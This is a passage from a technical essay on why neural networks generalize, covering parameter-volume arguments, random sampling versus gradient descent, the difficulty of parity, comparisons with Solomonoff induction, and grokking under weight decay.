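5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, clear the record, replace f with its square root, and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Suppose one pair of accuracies has a million times as many settings as another. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time at the common pair and might never reach the rare one. In this method, each visit to a pair raises the estimate for that pair and makes the walk less likely to return. The walk visits the two pairs equally often only when the estimate for the common pair is about a million times larger, so the ratios between the final estimates approximate the true ratios.

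Each step requires testing the network on the whole training set and 10,000 test images. To keep this manageable, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range around the peak. They divided this range among four or six parallel walks, which occasionally exchanged settings. The longest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walk.

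### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The base and deeper networks had about 76,000 weights each, and the wider one had about 152,000. For comparison, they trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent adapted to two-valued weights, using either the full training set or a small batch at each step. The table shows the test accuracy of full-batch gradient descent minus that of random sampling, in percentage points.

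| Dataset and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

All the gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four of the twelve grew between 300 and 600. On MNIST, the deeper network's gap rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points with full gradient descent and from 6.5 to 7.1 with small batches. On Fashion-MNIST, the small-batch gap rose from 7.3 to 8.4 points for the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. These increases may be noise, since the accuracy of the trained networks often varied by several points from run to run. The smallest gap at 600 images was still 5.4 points.

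The gap on MNIST also narrows partly because it is measured in percentage points, which have to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 images, the base network reached 28.5% with random sampling and 58.7% with gradient descent, so random sampling made about 1.7 times as many errors. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%, and random sampling made about 2.2 times as many errors. Measured by this ratio, gradient descent's advantage on MNIST grew. On Fashion-MNIST its advantage shrank by both measures, with the error ratio for the base network falling from about 1.7 to 1.4. So the evidence that random sampling catches up is less uniform than it looks in percentage points.

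A clearer trend is that the volume became more concentrated around its peak as the training set grew, in every network and on both datasets. Random networks that fit a larger training set have more similar test accuracies, so volume better predicts how any one of them will perform.

In the same experiment, the typical base network that fits 600 MNIST images scores 75.0%, while the typical one that fits only 30 scores 28.5%. A network that fits all 600 images also fits any 30 of them, so the networks that fit 30 images already include good ones. These are a small minority, and further examples remove most of the others. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise notes that, under the volume hypothesis, the solutions that training finds with a small dataset should have the largest volume for that dataset, even though solutions trained on more data generalize better.

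Pakman and colleagues conclude that training matters most when data are scarce and that volume becomes more important as data accumulate. This fits both the PAC-Bayes bound and the close match on 10,000 MNIST images. But the amount of data may not be the only reason the earlier studies disagreed. One experiment by Yang and colleagues used 250 MNIST images, within the range Pakman and colleagues tested, but its network had only 362 parameters. That is about 1.4 parameters per training image, compared with about 250 for the base network trained on 300 images. The published version of the molecular-dynamics study, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage of high-entropy states was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough. The strongest support for the volume hypothesis may therefore come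 from networks with few spare parameters, although the original puzzle was about networks with far more parameters than they need.

### Width and depth

Experiments have given mixed results on how width affects random sampling. Peleg and Hein found that increasing the width barely affected the test accuracy of guess and check or the probability of fitting the data, although it clearly helped SGD. In the two-valued networks of Pakman and colleagues, doubling the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random sampling by about 1 to 2.5 points in five of six cases and left it almost unchanged in the sixth.

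Results on the effect of depth also conflict. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, deeper networks generalized worse under guess and check, and worse or the same under SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects, and the 2022 entropy study found that depth helped.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorization, a simpler model in which the weights form several matrices and the output is their product. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from partial information about it. They prove that guess and check gets worse at this as the matrices get wider and better as more of them are multiplied together. They believe this is the first standard model in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

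A rough calculation helps explain the result. Each entry in the product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, and different entries are almost independent of each other. Knowing some entries then gives almost no information about the rest, so conditioning on the data barely helps. But a product of many matrices of fixed size tends to stretch a few directions far more than the others, so it is close to a low-rank matrix. This helps if the target also has low rank.

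This doesn't contradict the theorem about narrow teachers, because that guarantee also weakens when the student gets wider and the amount of data stays the same. But the infinitely wide approximation did well on MNIST, so width isn't harmful in every network. The difference arises because, under the prior, a ReLU network's outputs for similar images stay strongly correlated even at infinite width.

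## Which kind of simplicity is favoured?

If a random network's outputs for similar inputs are strongly correlated, the function changes slowly as the input changes, which is only one meaning of "simple". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists half a dozen definitions that researchers have applied to neural networks, including low frequency, few straight pieces in the boundary between classes, and being learnable by a model with few parameters. Paren expects these definitions to agree on most functions outside carefully constructed cases. We therefore need those cases to find out which kind of simplicity the bias favours.

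### Five functions, four measures

All five functions in this table take seven bits as input and have one-line programs, so their program lengths are nearly equal. The other values follow from the definitions.

| Function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Terms in the formula | Sensitivity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| are all seven bits 1? | 17.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
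| copy the first bit | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is the string a palindrome? | 56 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| is the number of ones odd? (parity) | 91 | 64 | 7 | 1 |

The formula column gives the number of terms in the shortest formula that joins "and" terms with "or", the form Valle Pérez and colleagues used. Sensitivity is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped one at a time, averaged over inputs. The critical sample ratio is the fraction of inputs for which at least one such flip changes the output.

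Copying one bit is as complex as parity by the critical sample ratio, because flipping the copied bit always changes the output. Parity's sensitivity is seven times that of copying one bit. Parity has the maximum complexity for seven bits under the formula measure, since no two of its 64 terms can merge, but this depends on which operations formulas may use. If they may also use "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, parity needs only six operations.

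Parity has intermediate Lempel-Ziv complexity. Its outputs split into 13 words, compared with three for copying a bit and roughly 20 for a random string of the same length. This measure also depends on the order in which we list the inputs, which isn't a property of the function. In a scrambled order, even the outputs from copying a bit would look random. Valle Pérez and colleagues use numerical order and argue that any simple order would give much the same result.

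Valle Pérez and colleagues use a measure based on one- and two-bit flips, which does not show how unusual parity is. Every one-bit flip changes parity and no two-bit flip does, so the shares of flips that change the output are 1 and 0. Their sum is 1, exactly the average for functions picked at random.

For Boolean functions, low frequency is the same as low sensitivity. If we code the bits as −1 and 1, we can write any Boolean function as a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the bits, where parities of larger subsets are higher-frequency waves. The squares of the weights add up to one, and the average subset size, weighted by those squares, equals the sensitivity. Copying a bit is a single wave of frequency 1, and the parity of all seven bits is a single wave of frequency 7.

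### Why parity is rare in random networks

In an infinitely wide ReLU network with two hidden layers, no bias terms and seven input bits coded as −1 and 1, two input vectors that differ in one bit start with a correlation of 5/7, or about 0.71. The first hidden layer raises this to 0.76 and the second to 0.80. The two outputs are Gaussian, so at that correlation they have opposite signs about 21% of the time. Across seven bits, this gives such a network with random parameters an average sensitivity of about 1.4, compared with 3.5 for a function picked uniformly from all 2^128 possible functions.

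Parity has opposite signs on the two inputs in each of the 448 neighbouring pairs. This helps explain why De Palma and colleagues found such a small probability for it.

A network can represent parity with few units, though. Seven hidden ReLU units can each take an incoming weight of 1 from every bit (now coded as 0 and 1), with thresholds from 0 to 6. Adding their outputs with weights 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2 produces a zigzag that equals 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. The construction fails unless each unit's incoming weights are nearly equal and the slopes nearly cancel, so these settings occupy little volume in parameter space.

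### Why gradients don't help with parity

Gradient training has a separate problem, which grows with the number of bits. Suppose the label is the parity of a subset of n bits, and the learner doesn't know which subset. The subset has to be unknown because otherwise we could initialize the network at the solution, as Dmitry Vaintrob points out in *The subset parity learning problem*.

With squared error, the gradient depends on the subset only through the average product of the label and the derivative of the network's output. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the squares of this average, summed over all 2^n possible subsets, can't exceed the average squared derivative. For a typical subset, the squared average is therefore at most 2^−n of that amount. With 100 bits, this fraction is about 10^−30, and it would take something like 10^30 examples per step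 to distinguish this average from chance.

Vaintrob compares this to hunting for treasure with a box that gives a true "warmer" or "colder" reading about once in 10^30 presses and a random one otherwise. But the problem is easy to solve by other means, because each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in 100 unknowns. A computer can therefore find the subset from little more than 100 examples.

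With seven bits there are only 128 subsets, so this argument alone doesn't rule out learning parity. Networks can also learn the parity of a small subset of a longer input. Paren cites earlier experiments in which standard networks learned the parity of k out of n bits in a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k.

### Copying, palindromes and very long computations

Skalse accepts that some functions with short programs have small parameter volumes. One of his examples is copying a whole string of bits from input to output. He says a network trained only on odd numbers won't reliably copy even ones.

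The reason is that a program can copy any number of bits with one loop, while a fully connected network has separate weights for each output. The two-input perceptron copies a particular bit with probability 1/8, so two of them, one for each output, would copy both bits with probability 1/64. Each further output lowers the probability again. Training on odd numbers also leaves the last bit undetermined, because "always 1" fits the data as well as copying does.

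Another participant in the same discussion suggested that "simple" should mean smooth. Skalse replied that copying is very smooth. His other example, recognizing palindromes, raises a similar difficulty for sensitivity as a measure of simplicity. On seven bits its sensitivity is 1.5, close to the average for the random ReLU network above, so by that measure it should be no harder than what such networks usually compute. But the network has to build a separate comparison for every pair of positions, and nothing makes it treat the pairs alike. Skalse gives no measurements for either example, so how small their volumes are remains open.

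Other participants pointed to running time. A program of a few lines can run a nine-state Turing machine that halts only after an astronomical number of steps, then add that number to its input. A network would have to be larger than the universe to do the same. Ordinary programs that repeat one procedure many times cause a milder version of the problem, because a feedforward network needs new layers for each repetition.

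Skalse answers that the bias is relative to what an architecture can represent easily. He sees much of the work on new architectures as an effort to make more functions easy to represent, for example by adding units designed for arithmetic. This seems right to me, but it weakens the original claim. The claim that networks favour simple functions is a prediction only if we can say which functions are simple for a given architecture before we look at what it learns.

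### Transformers and sensitivity

Sensitivity does predict a good deal about transformers. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) drew random transformers and LSTMs from four weight distributions and measured their sensitivity on 10,000 bit strings. The transformers were much more concentrated at very low sensitivity than the LSTMs. With the initializations used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

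In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a case where this preference hurts. They flipped each input bit with some probability during training but kept the label of the original string, then tested whether the network had learned the original function. This noise can make a simpler function the best predictor. Suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 25%. Even when all three bits are 1 in the noisy input, the label is 1 only 42% of the time (0.75³), so the best predictor outputs 0 for every input.

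On functions of a few randomly chosen bits, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but typically failed on clean data. The best predictor for the noisy data was rarely more sensitive than the original function and often less sensitive, so a bias towards low sensitivity would not favour the original.

The preference isn't absolute. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 from noisy inputs, and did so more often than LSTMs. The best predictor on noisy parity data is parity itself, so no simpler function fits equally well.

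### How close is the prior to a prior over programs?

Solomonoff induction is the standard ideal of learning that favours short programs. It combines the predictions of all programs, giving each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the data well. No computer can carry it out exactly. Its total error, measured in bits, is at most the error of the true data-generating program plus roughly the length of that program.

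Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a similar guarantee for a Bayesian learner that starts from a uniform distribution over a neural network's parameters. Let w be any parameter setting that predicts well. Over n labels,

total error ≤ error of w + nε + C(w, ε)

For any tolerance ε > 0, the description length in parameters, C, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of parameter volume where the predicted log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w on every possible input.

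The proof is short:

1. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is an average over all parameter settings.
2. Ignoring every setting outside the region close to w can only lower this average.
3. Inside the region, each setting gives the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w gives it.
4. The average is therefore at least the region's share of the volume times that probability, and taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

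Suppose w has an average error of 0.1 bits per label, ε is 0.01 and C is 2,000 bits. Over 10,000 labels, the learner's total error is at most 3,100 bits, or 0.31 bits per label. Over 100,000 labels, it is at most 0.13 bits per label, because C does not grow with the number of labels.

Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, this bound doesn't require the examples to come independently from one distribution. It still holds if a classifier is trained on images of animals outdoors and then used on images of animals indoors, provided w predicts well on both. But a parameter setting counts as close to w only if it agrees with w on every possible input, which makes the volume smaller and C larger. The bound also limits only the total extra error, so much of it could come just after the switch to indoor images.

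### Can networks and programs stand in for each other?

The bound holds for any parametrized family of functions, including polynomials. It becomes a statement about programs only if C is small whenever a short program predicts well. Bushnaq compares the network with a universal computer that has limited memory and running time, and states two conjectures:

- **From networks to programs.** A Bayesian learner over time-limited programs predicts as well as any setting of the network, apart from an extra cost of C plus the bits needed to describe the architecture as a program.
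- **From programs to networks.** A Bayesian learner over network parameters predicts as well as any time-limited program, apart from an extra cost of the program's length plus the bits needed to build the computer inside the network.

If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like switching programming languages. Bushnaq expects something like the one from networks to programs to hold, since a computer with enough time can simulate a network to any precision. He thinks the one from programs to networks is false for arbitrary architectures, because many can't simulate a general computer.

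Bushnaq hoped it would hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate one, but he couldn't prove it. The obstacle is that a short program leaves many units unused, if each bit of the program is stored in its own ReLU unit. A strongly negative bias can keep the unused units inactive, but then the bias can't vary freely, and the other weights must not grow large enough to overcome it. Each unused unit therefore reduces the volume somewhat. In his attempts, this multiplied the program's length in the bound by a factor above one, whereas unused bits in a real computer have no such effect.

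In the comments on *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a published discussion with Bushnaq and Vaintrob, Kaarel Hänni suggests that a network resembles a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, more than a program. A short program that runs for a long time may need an enormous circuit, so a prior over small circuits is the more plausible match. Nobody in the discussion had shown that drawing circuits uniformly up to some size favours simple functions in the required way, or that a network's prior resembles such a draw.

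Hänni also doubts that the infinitely wide prior behaves like either. For inputs coded as −1 and 1, he and Vaintrob calculated that this prior amounts to fitting a weighted sum of parities, where each parity's weight depends only on how many bits it involves. They warned that they had only loosely checked the calculation. Such fitting is closer to fitting a polynomial than to finding a circuit, because the network never builds intermediate results. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise explanations based on the neural tangent kernel for neglecting feature learning.

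### Can training reach the favoured solution?

A Bayesian learner takes every parameter setting into account, but gradient descent can only follow a path from its starting point. Vaintrob therefore argues that a solution needs a "learning story", a series of gradual improvements that connects it to a typical random initialization. Training favours the most efficient way to modify what the network already computes, which need not lead to the solution with the most volume. Hänni illustrates the same point with the wheel, which is simple but has been hard for evolution to reach by small changes.

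Parity is their main example. Its prior volume is tiny, so a network that fails to learn it might just be following the prior. With enough data, though, the prior no longer explains the failure. Suppose it takes 100,000 bits to specify parameters that compute the parity of a certain subset of 100 bits. By Bushnaq's bound, a Bayesian learner's total error is then at most about 100,000 bits, or 0.01 bits per label over ten million examples. Gradient training on the same examples still has almost no signal to follow. SGD would learn nothing, whereas guess and check would eventually find a good solution after an enormous number of guesses.

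This is a strong objection to treating training as a low-compute form of Solomonoff induction, and Bushnaq largely accepts it, calling his own account a simplified first story. It is less clear how often the objection matters outside parity, since many targets offer intermediate steps. With bits coded as −1 and 1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a part that depends on one bit, which a network can learn first and then extend, whereas the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no such part. A comment on *The subset parity learning problem* points to theoretical work that explains, in a toy setting, why networks tend to find algorithms they can learn incrementally.

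Many interpretability researchers are more optimistic and describe deep learning as a tractable form of program synthesis, meaning a search for simple programs built from reusable parts. Their best evidence comes from studying how trained networks compute. One small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 by placing them on circles and combining angles, and an image classifier detects cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and bodywork. These cases show that training can find compact procedures, but clean examples are rare, and they don't show that training usually finds such procedures.

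Defenders of this view acknowledge that they have no agreed definition of a program in a continuous space of parameters, where one mechanism can change smoothly into another. They also can't yet explain how gradient descent avoids an exponentially long search through programs. One proposal is that programs with shared parts lie close together in parameter space, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones. If so, the learning stories that Vaintrob asks for would usually exist, and parity would be an exception because it has no useful simpler version. This is still a conjecture about paths through parameter space, and measurements of volume can't test it.

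Paren's experiments show that reachability matters even when the data clearly favour the right answer. He trained transformers for a fixed number of steps on the parity of half the input bits. Beyond a certain point, adding distinct examples lowered the final accuracy. Doubling the width and the number of steps while raising the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000 also made the results worse. More examples of this kind should help a Bayesian learner. The transformers' accuracy on the training examples was also low, so they had not yet found any solution that fitted the data. Letting the number of steps grow with the dataset reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

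In the same study, ordinary fully connected networks improved steadily with more data and did better than the transformers on the most complex parities, while the transformers did better with noisy labels. This is consistent with a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the networks differed in more than architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and were trained with a lower learning rate. They also used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), neither of which the fully connected networks used.

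## Does the bias need weight decay or a shortage of parameters?

Parameter volume can favour compact solutions even without weight decay, dropout or a shortage of parameters. Each parameter that has to take a particular value reduces a solution's volume, so solutions that leave more parameters free tend to occupy more of the parameter space. A trained network's preference for simple functions might still come from other constraints and have little to do with volume. Weight decay and dropout both constrain a network during training, and a network with too few parameters to store its training labels has to find a rule to fit them.

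### What stored answers cost

Suppose a network has to fit 1,000 training examples with one-bit labels (the numbers here are illustrative). A lookup solution has to get 1,000 bits right, but its answers on all other inputs can be anything, so about one parameter setting in 2^1000 stores the labels. Suppose also that a rule gives the right label for every input, and that implementing it fixes 300 bits' worth of parameters. About one setting in 2^300 then implements the rule, so the rule has 2^700 times the volume of the lookup solutions.

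The number of spare parameters doesn't affect this ratio. If the parameters together hold 2,000 random bits, 2^1000 settings store the labels and 2^1700 implement the rule. If they hold a million bits, the counts are 2^999,000 and 2^999,700. This is the padding argument applied to two ways of fitting the same data. A network with room for only 500 bits would have to use the rule because it couldn't store the labels. Larger networks can store the labels, but hardly any of the settings that fit the data do.

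With 200 labels, the result reverses. Storing them takes 200 bits and the rule still takes 300, so storage has 2^100 times the volume. The volumes are equal at 300 labels. The solution with the most volume is the one that fits the data with the fewest constraints on the parameters, and for a small dataset that can be a list of answers rather than a rule.

Real weights are continuous, but we can use the same method to count the bits needed to specify them. A weight that can take any value needs no bits, and one that must fall in a range with a prior probability of 1/1024 needs 10 bits.

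### What the calculation assumes

One bit per label is about right for random labels if the network stores them as efficiently as possible. The 2^1000 possible labellings of 1,000 examples share a total probability of one, so they can't all take fewer than 1,000 bits. A real network may need more, since it also has to recognize each input, and that would favor learning the rule over memorizing the labels.

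When labels follow a rule, however, a network can often fit them with fewer bits by using part of the pattern. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to specify and is right on 99% of inputs. The network can then store only the rule and its exceptions. Specifying which 1% of the examples are exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the totals in bits are as follows.

| Training labels | Store every label | Crude rule plus stored exceptions | Exact rule |
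|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 104 | 300 |
| 200 | 200 | 116 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 181 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 908 | 300 |

The crude rule now has the most volume between about 110 and 2,500 labels. At 1,000 labels, where the first calculation strongly favored the exact rule, the crude rule has 2^119 times as much volume. Comparing only pure storage with a perfect rule leaves out the mixtures, which I expect to matter more for most real tasks.

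The calculation also assumes that spare units don't interfere with the units in use. In a real network, a spare unit with random weights adds noise to the output unless something switches it off. In the one-hidden-layer students that Buzaglo and colleagues studied, each spare unit needs an outgoing weight of zero, which fixes two bits if a weight has four possible values. If storage uses 100 units and the rule uses 30, the rule leaves 70 more units to switch off, and its advantage falls from 2^700 to 2^560. Widening the network further fixes the same number of extra bits for both solutions, so the advantage still doesn't depend on the total number of units. In deeper students, every weight from a spare unit to a unit in use has to be zero. A solution that uses fewer units has fewer of these weights, so interference favors the compact solution.

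Bushnaq's attempted proof for transformers ran into the same problem because a factor multiplied the length of the program. With a factor of four, the rule would need 1,200 bits, so storage would take fewer bits at 1,000 labels and the rule would take fewer only above 1,200. Interference can greatly raise this threshold, but the threshold still exists if the number of bits the rule needs stops growing as the network gets larger. That condition may not hold. In matrix factorization, for example, products of random matrices lose their tendency towards low rank as the matrices get wider, so a low-rank target takes up less and less volume.

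### Switching rules as the data grow

Trained networks do switch between solutions roughly as this bookkeeping suggests. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the solution that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

total cost = L + N · c

L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and c is the number of bits per label that the solution leaves unexplained. A simple but unreliable solution has a low L and a high c, so it is favored only when N is small.

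The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They coloured the digits red or green and controlled how often the colour matched the label. In one version, colour matched 75% of the time and the digit's shape always determined the label. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape.

In the other version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless, because the label it indicated depended on which of two "environments" an image came from. A watermark in the last column of pixels identified the environment, using one of 50 random patterns for each. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to get every label right. The networks used shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched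 to the watermark when they had more. The switch took more data when there were more patterns.

To estimate L for one feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled the other features so that only that one was informative. They trained new networks on larger and larger portions of the data, and used each one to predict the next block of labels. L is the total number of extra bits needed to encode the labels using these predictions instead of the final network's. Across all their variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The real networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because a network can use some of both features near the switching point.

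A shortage of parameters can't explain these switches. The networks had about 850,000 parameters, about three for each of the 280,000 images in the full collection. But the experiment doesn't measure parameter volume. L comes from training networks of the same kind, so it includes any preferences the optimizer adds, and a feature counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples. The networks were also trained with weak weight decay, with a strength of 0.0001. The result supports the idea that the amount of data determines which solution is favored, but leaves open whether parameter volume is the source of that preference.

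The watermark case also shows that more data does not always produce better rules. The additional data led the networks away from shape, the feature that would still work in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

### Is random sampling free of regularization?

Guess and check uses no weight decay, but it does need a distribution to draw the parameters from, and any such distribution limits how large the weights are likely to be. If the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and spread σ, the posterior density of a parameter setting θ is proportional to

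exp(−loss(θ) − |θ|² / 2σ²)

where |θ|² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term has exactly the form of an L2 penalty, the penalty on squared weights that weight decay corresponds to in plain gradient descent. Its strength is 1/σ². Under this prior, a weight of five times the usual spread is about 18 bits less likely than one near zero, so a solution that needs 100 such weights pays about 1,800 bits for their size alone.

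Scherlis and Belrose derive the same trade-off for a whole region of parameter space. With a Gaussian prior, the description length of a region is a constant, plus half the average squared weight in units of σ², minus the logarithm of the region's plain volume. A region can therefore have a short description because it is large, close to the origin, or both.

Even so, sampling from a Gaussian isn't the same as training with weight decay. In the two-weight linear model from earlier, sampling leaves the weight that the data don't fix at a typical random size, while weight decay shrinks it to zero. A million unconstrained weights with a spread of 0.01 give a random network a weight norm |θ| of about 10, and sampling does nothing to reduce it. Training with a penalty selects the setting with the best score, while the result of sampling also depends on how many settings there are.

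In some networks, the simplicity bias doesn't depend on limiting the size of the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by 1,000 makes the outputs larger but doesn't change their signs. Each classification function therefore has the same probability under a Gaussian prior with σ = 1 as under one with σ = 1,000, although the equivalent L2 penalty is a million times weaker for the second prior. The simplicity bias in such a network depends only on the direction of the parameter vector.

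This argument has limits. The relative spread of different weights still matters, as it did for the two-input perceptron. In tanh networks, the overall spread also matters a great deal, because wide priors weaken the preference for simple functions. If we require a low cross-entropy loss as well as the right labels, the size of the weights matters even for ReLU networks, because larger outputs lower the loss. "Without regularization" therefore fairly describes guess and check on the labels of a ReLU network, but in other set-ups the choice of prior may account for some of the bias.

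### Weight decay and late generalization

The clearest evidence for what weight decay does comes from grokking, in which a network reaches nearly perfect training accuracy early, stays at chance on test examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. The network already fits the training data long before it generalizes, so something other than the training labels must move it to a different solution.

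Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay moves a network from memorizing to generalizing. They suppose that the network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, where a circuit is an internal mechanism that maps inputs to outputs. Once both get the training labels right, larger outputs still reduce the cross-entropy loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The circuit that produces larger outputs from the same weight norm is more "efficient", and training gradually strengthens it at the other's expense. Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it fits the training data, occurs when the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. They tested this in a small simulation that used two fixed tables of answers with adjustable strengths. The delay disappeared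 when they made both tables equally fast to learn, and the generalizing table never took over when they made it less efficient.

Their account depends on dataset size in the same way as the stored-labels calculation. A memorizing circuit has to change with nearly every new example, so it needs a larger weight norm as the dataset grows, while a generalizing circuit doesn't. Varma and colleagues checked this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. With more examples, networks trained to memorize random labels needed a larger weight norm to produce outputs of the same size. Generalizing networks needed the same norm at every dataset size.

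There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a dataset smaller than that. The researchers confirmed this by training a network on all the possible sums until it generalized perfectly, then continuing to train it on only a subset. Below a certain subset size, its test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, because storing the smaller set of examples had become more efficient than using the rule. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to where the collapse occurred, as one would expect if it depends only on the relative efficiency of the circuits.

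They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended at middling test accuracy, apparently with a mixture of the two circuits. Others stayed at similar accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

However, weight norm and parameter volume can favour different solutions. Suppose a rule needs ten weights of size 10, and storage needs 900 weights of size 1. The squared norms are 1,000 and 900, so an L2 penalty slightly favours storage. Suppose also that each of these weights has to be within 0.5 of its target, and that the prior is a Gaussian with a spread of 10. The rule then takes about 54 bits to specify and storage about 4,190. Volume overwhelmingly favours the rule because volume depends mainly on how many weights have to be right, whereas the penalty depends on how large they are.

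Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because other researchers have observed grokking without it. Without weight decay, grokking occurs more slowly and is often much harder to produce. They suspect that some other effect, perhaps a preference built into gradient descent, adds to the effect of weight decay. The other effect could also be a difference in volume, but their experiments don't test this.

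### The volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose measured volume directly, but only around individual trained networks. They trained two versions of an image network with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, one normally and one "poisoned" with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The extra term made the poisoned version generalize worse while still fitting the training data. At the end of training, the region of parameter space where outputs stayed nearly the same as the trained network's was smaller for the poisoned version.

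For much of the training, the poisoned network had the larger region. Its region became smaller than the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its errors on new images began to diverge. The researchers attribute the early order to the extra term, which at first slowed all learning, because a network that has learned less has a larger region around it. Comparing volumes is therefore informative only if the networks fit the training data about equally well.

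The poisoned network is a poor stand-in for a lookup solution, so this is not a good comparison between a lookup solution and a rule. The poisoned network had to learn wrong answers on extra images, which should reduce its volume, whereas a lookup solution can give any answers outside the training set. The measurement also requires outputs on held-out images to stay almost the same, which excludes the freedom that gives lookup solutions most of their combined volume. In the example with 1,000 labels, the figure of 2^−1000 covers every possible way of answering the other inputs, while a measurement around one network covers only one of those ways.

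The volume estimates are very uncertain. Increasing every distance in a 3.4-million-dimensional region by 1% multiplies its volume by about 10^14,700. Most of a long, thin region's volume lies in directions that random sampling almost never hits, so the simplest estimate is typically far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by sampling more often in directions that seemed flat, and the poisoned network still had the smaller volume. But both figures are still effectively lower bounds, so the true volumes could be in the opposite order.

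Their estimate for Pythia 31M, one in 10^360,000,000, suggests how large the gap may be. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. Either the estimate is much too low, or many of the trained weights lie far outside the range that is likely at initialization.

The method may also miss spare parameters. When the researchers tightened the tolerance on Pythia's outputs, the estimated volume shrank as fast as it would if every parameter mattered. They suggest this is because they compared outputs instead of losses, or because the Gaussian prior cuts off the flat directions. The sampling could also contribute. A random direction changes all the parameters at once, including the ones that matter, so the distance the network can move in that direction shrinks with the tolerance even if most parameters are free.

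### The total volume of memorizing and generalizing solutions

Testing the stored-labels argument requires knowing the total volume of each kind of solution. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated something close to this for the kind of task on which networks grok. They used the molecular-dynamics method of Yang and colleagues to estimate the relative volume of every combination of training loss and test accuracy.

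Their network was a one-layer transformer with hundreds of thousands of parameters. It had to compute one of three formulas modulo 67, with half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers as training data. When trained with AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay, the network learned x + y and x² + y after a delay, but never learned x³ + xy² + y.

For the first two formulas, among settings with the same low training loss, those with high test accuracy had the most volume. A network drawn at random from all settings with that loss would typically generalize, while a network trained to the same loss with AdamW was often still memorizing. The volume didn't dip between the memorizing and generalizing settings, so a narrow passage between them doesn't explain the long delay. Zhang and colleagues compare the delay to the slow settling of glass, and suggest that gradients become too small to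 move the network quickly once the training loss is low.

For the third formula, the settings that took up the largest volume did not generalize. Some settings reached a test accuracy of about 20%, well above the 1.5% expected by chance, but they were a minority. We can roughly estimate what this implies by counting bits as in the stored-labels example. A label with 67 possible values takes about 6.07 bits, so storing some 2,240 of them takes at least about 13,600 bits. If the sampling was accurate, implementing x³ + xy² + y in this network takes more than that, even though the formula, like the one for parity, is short.

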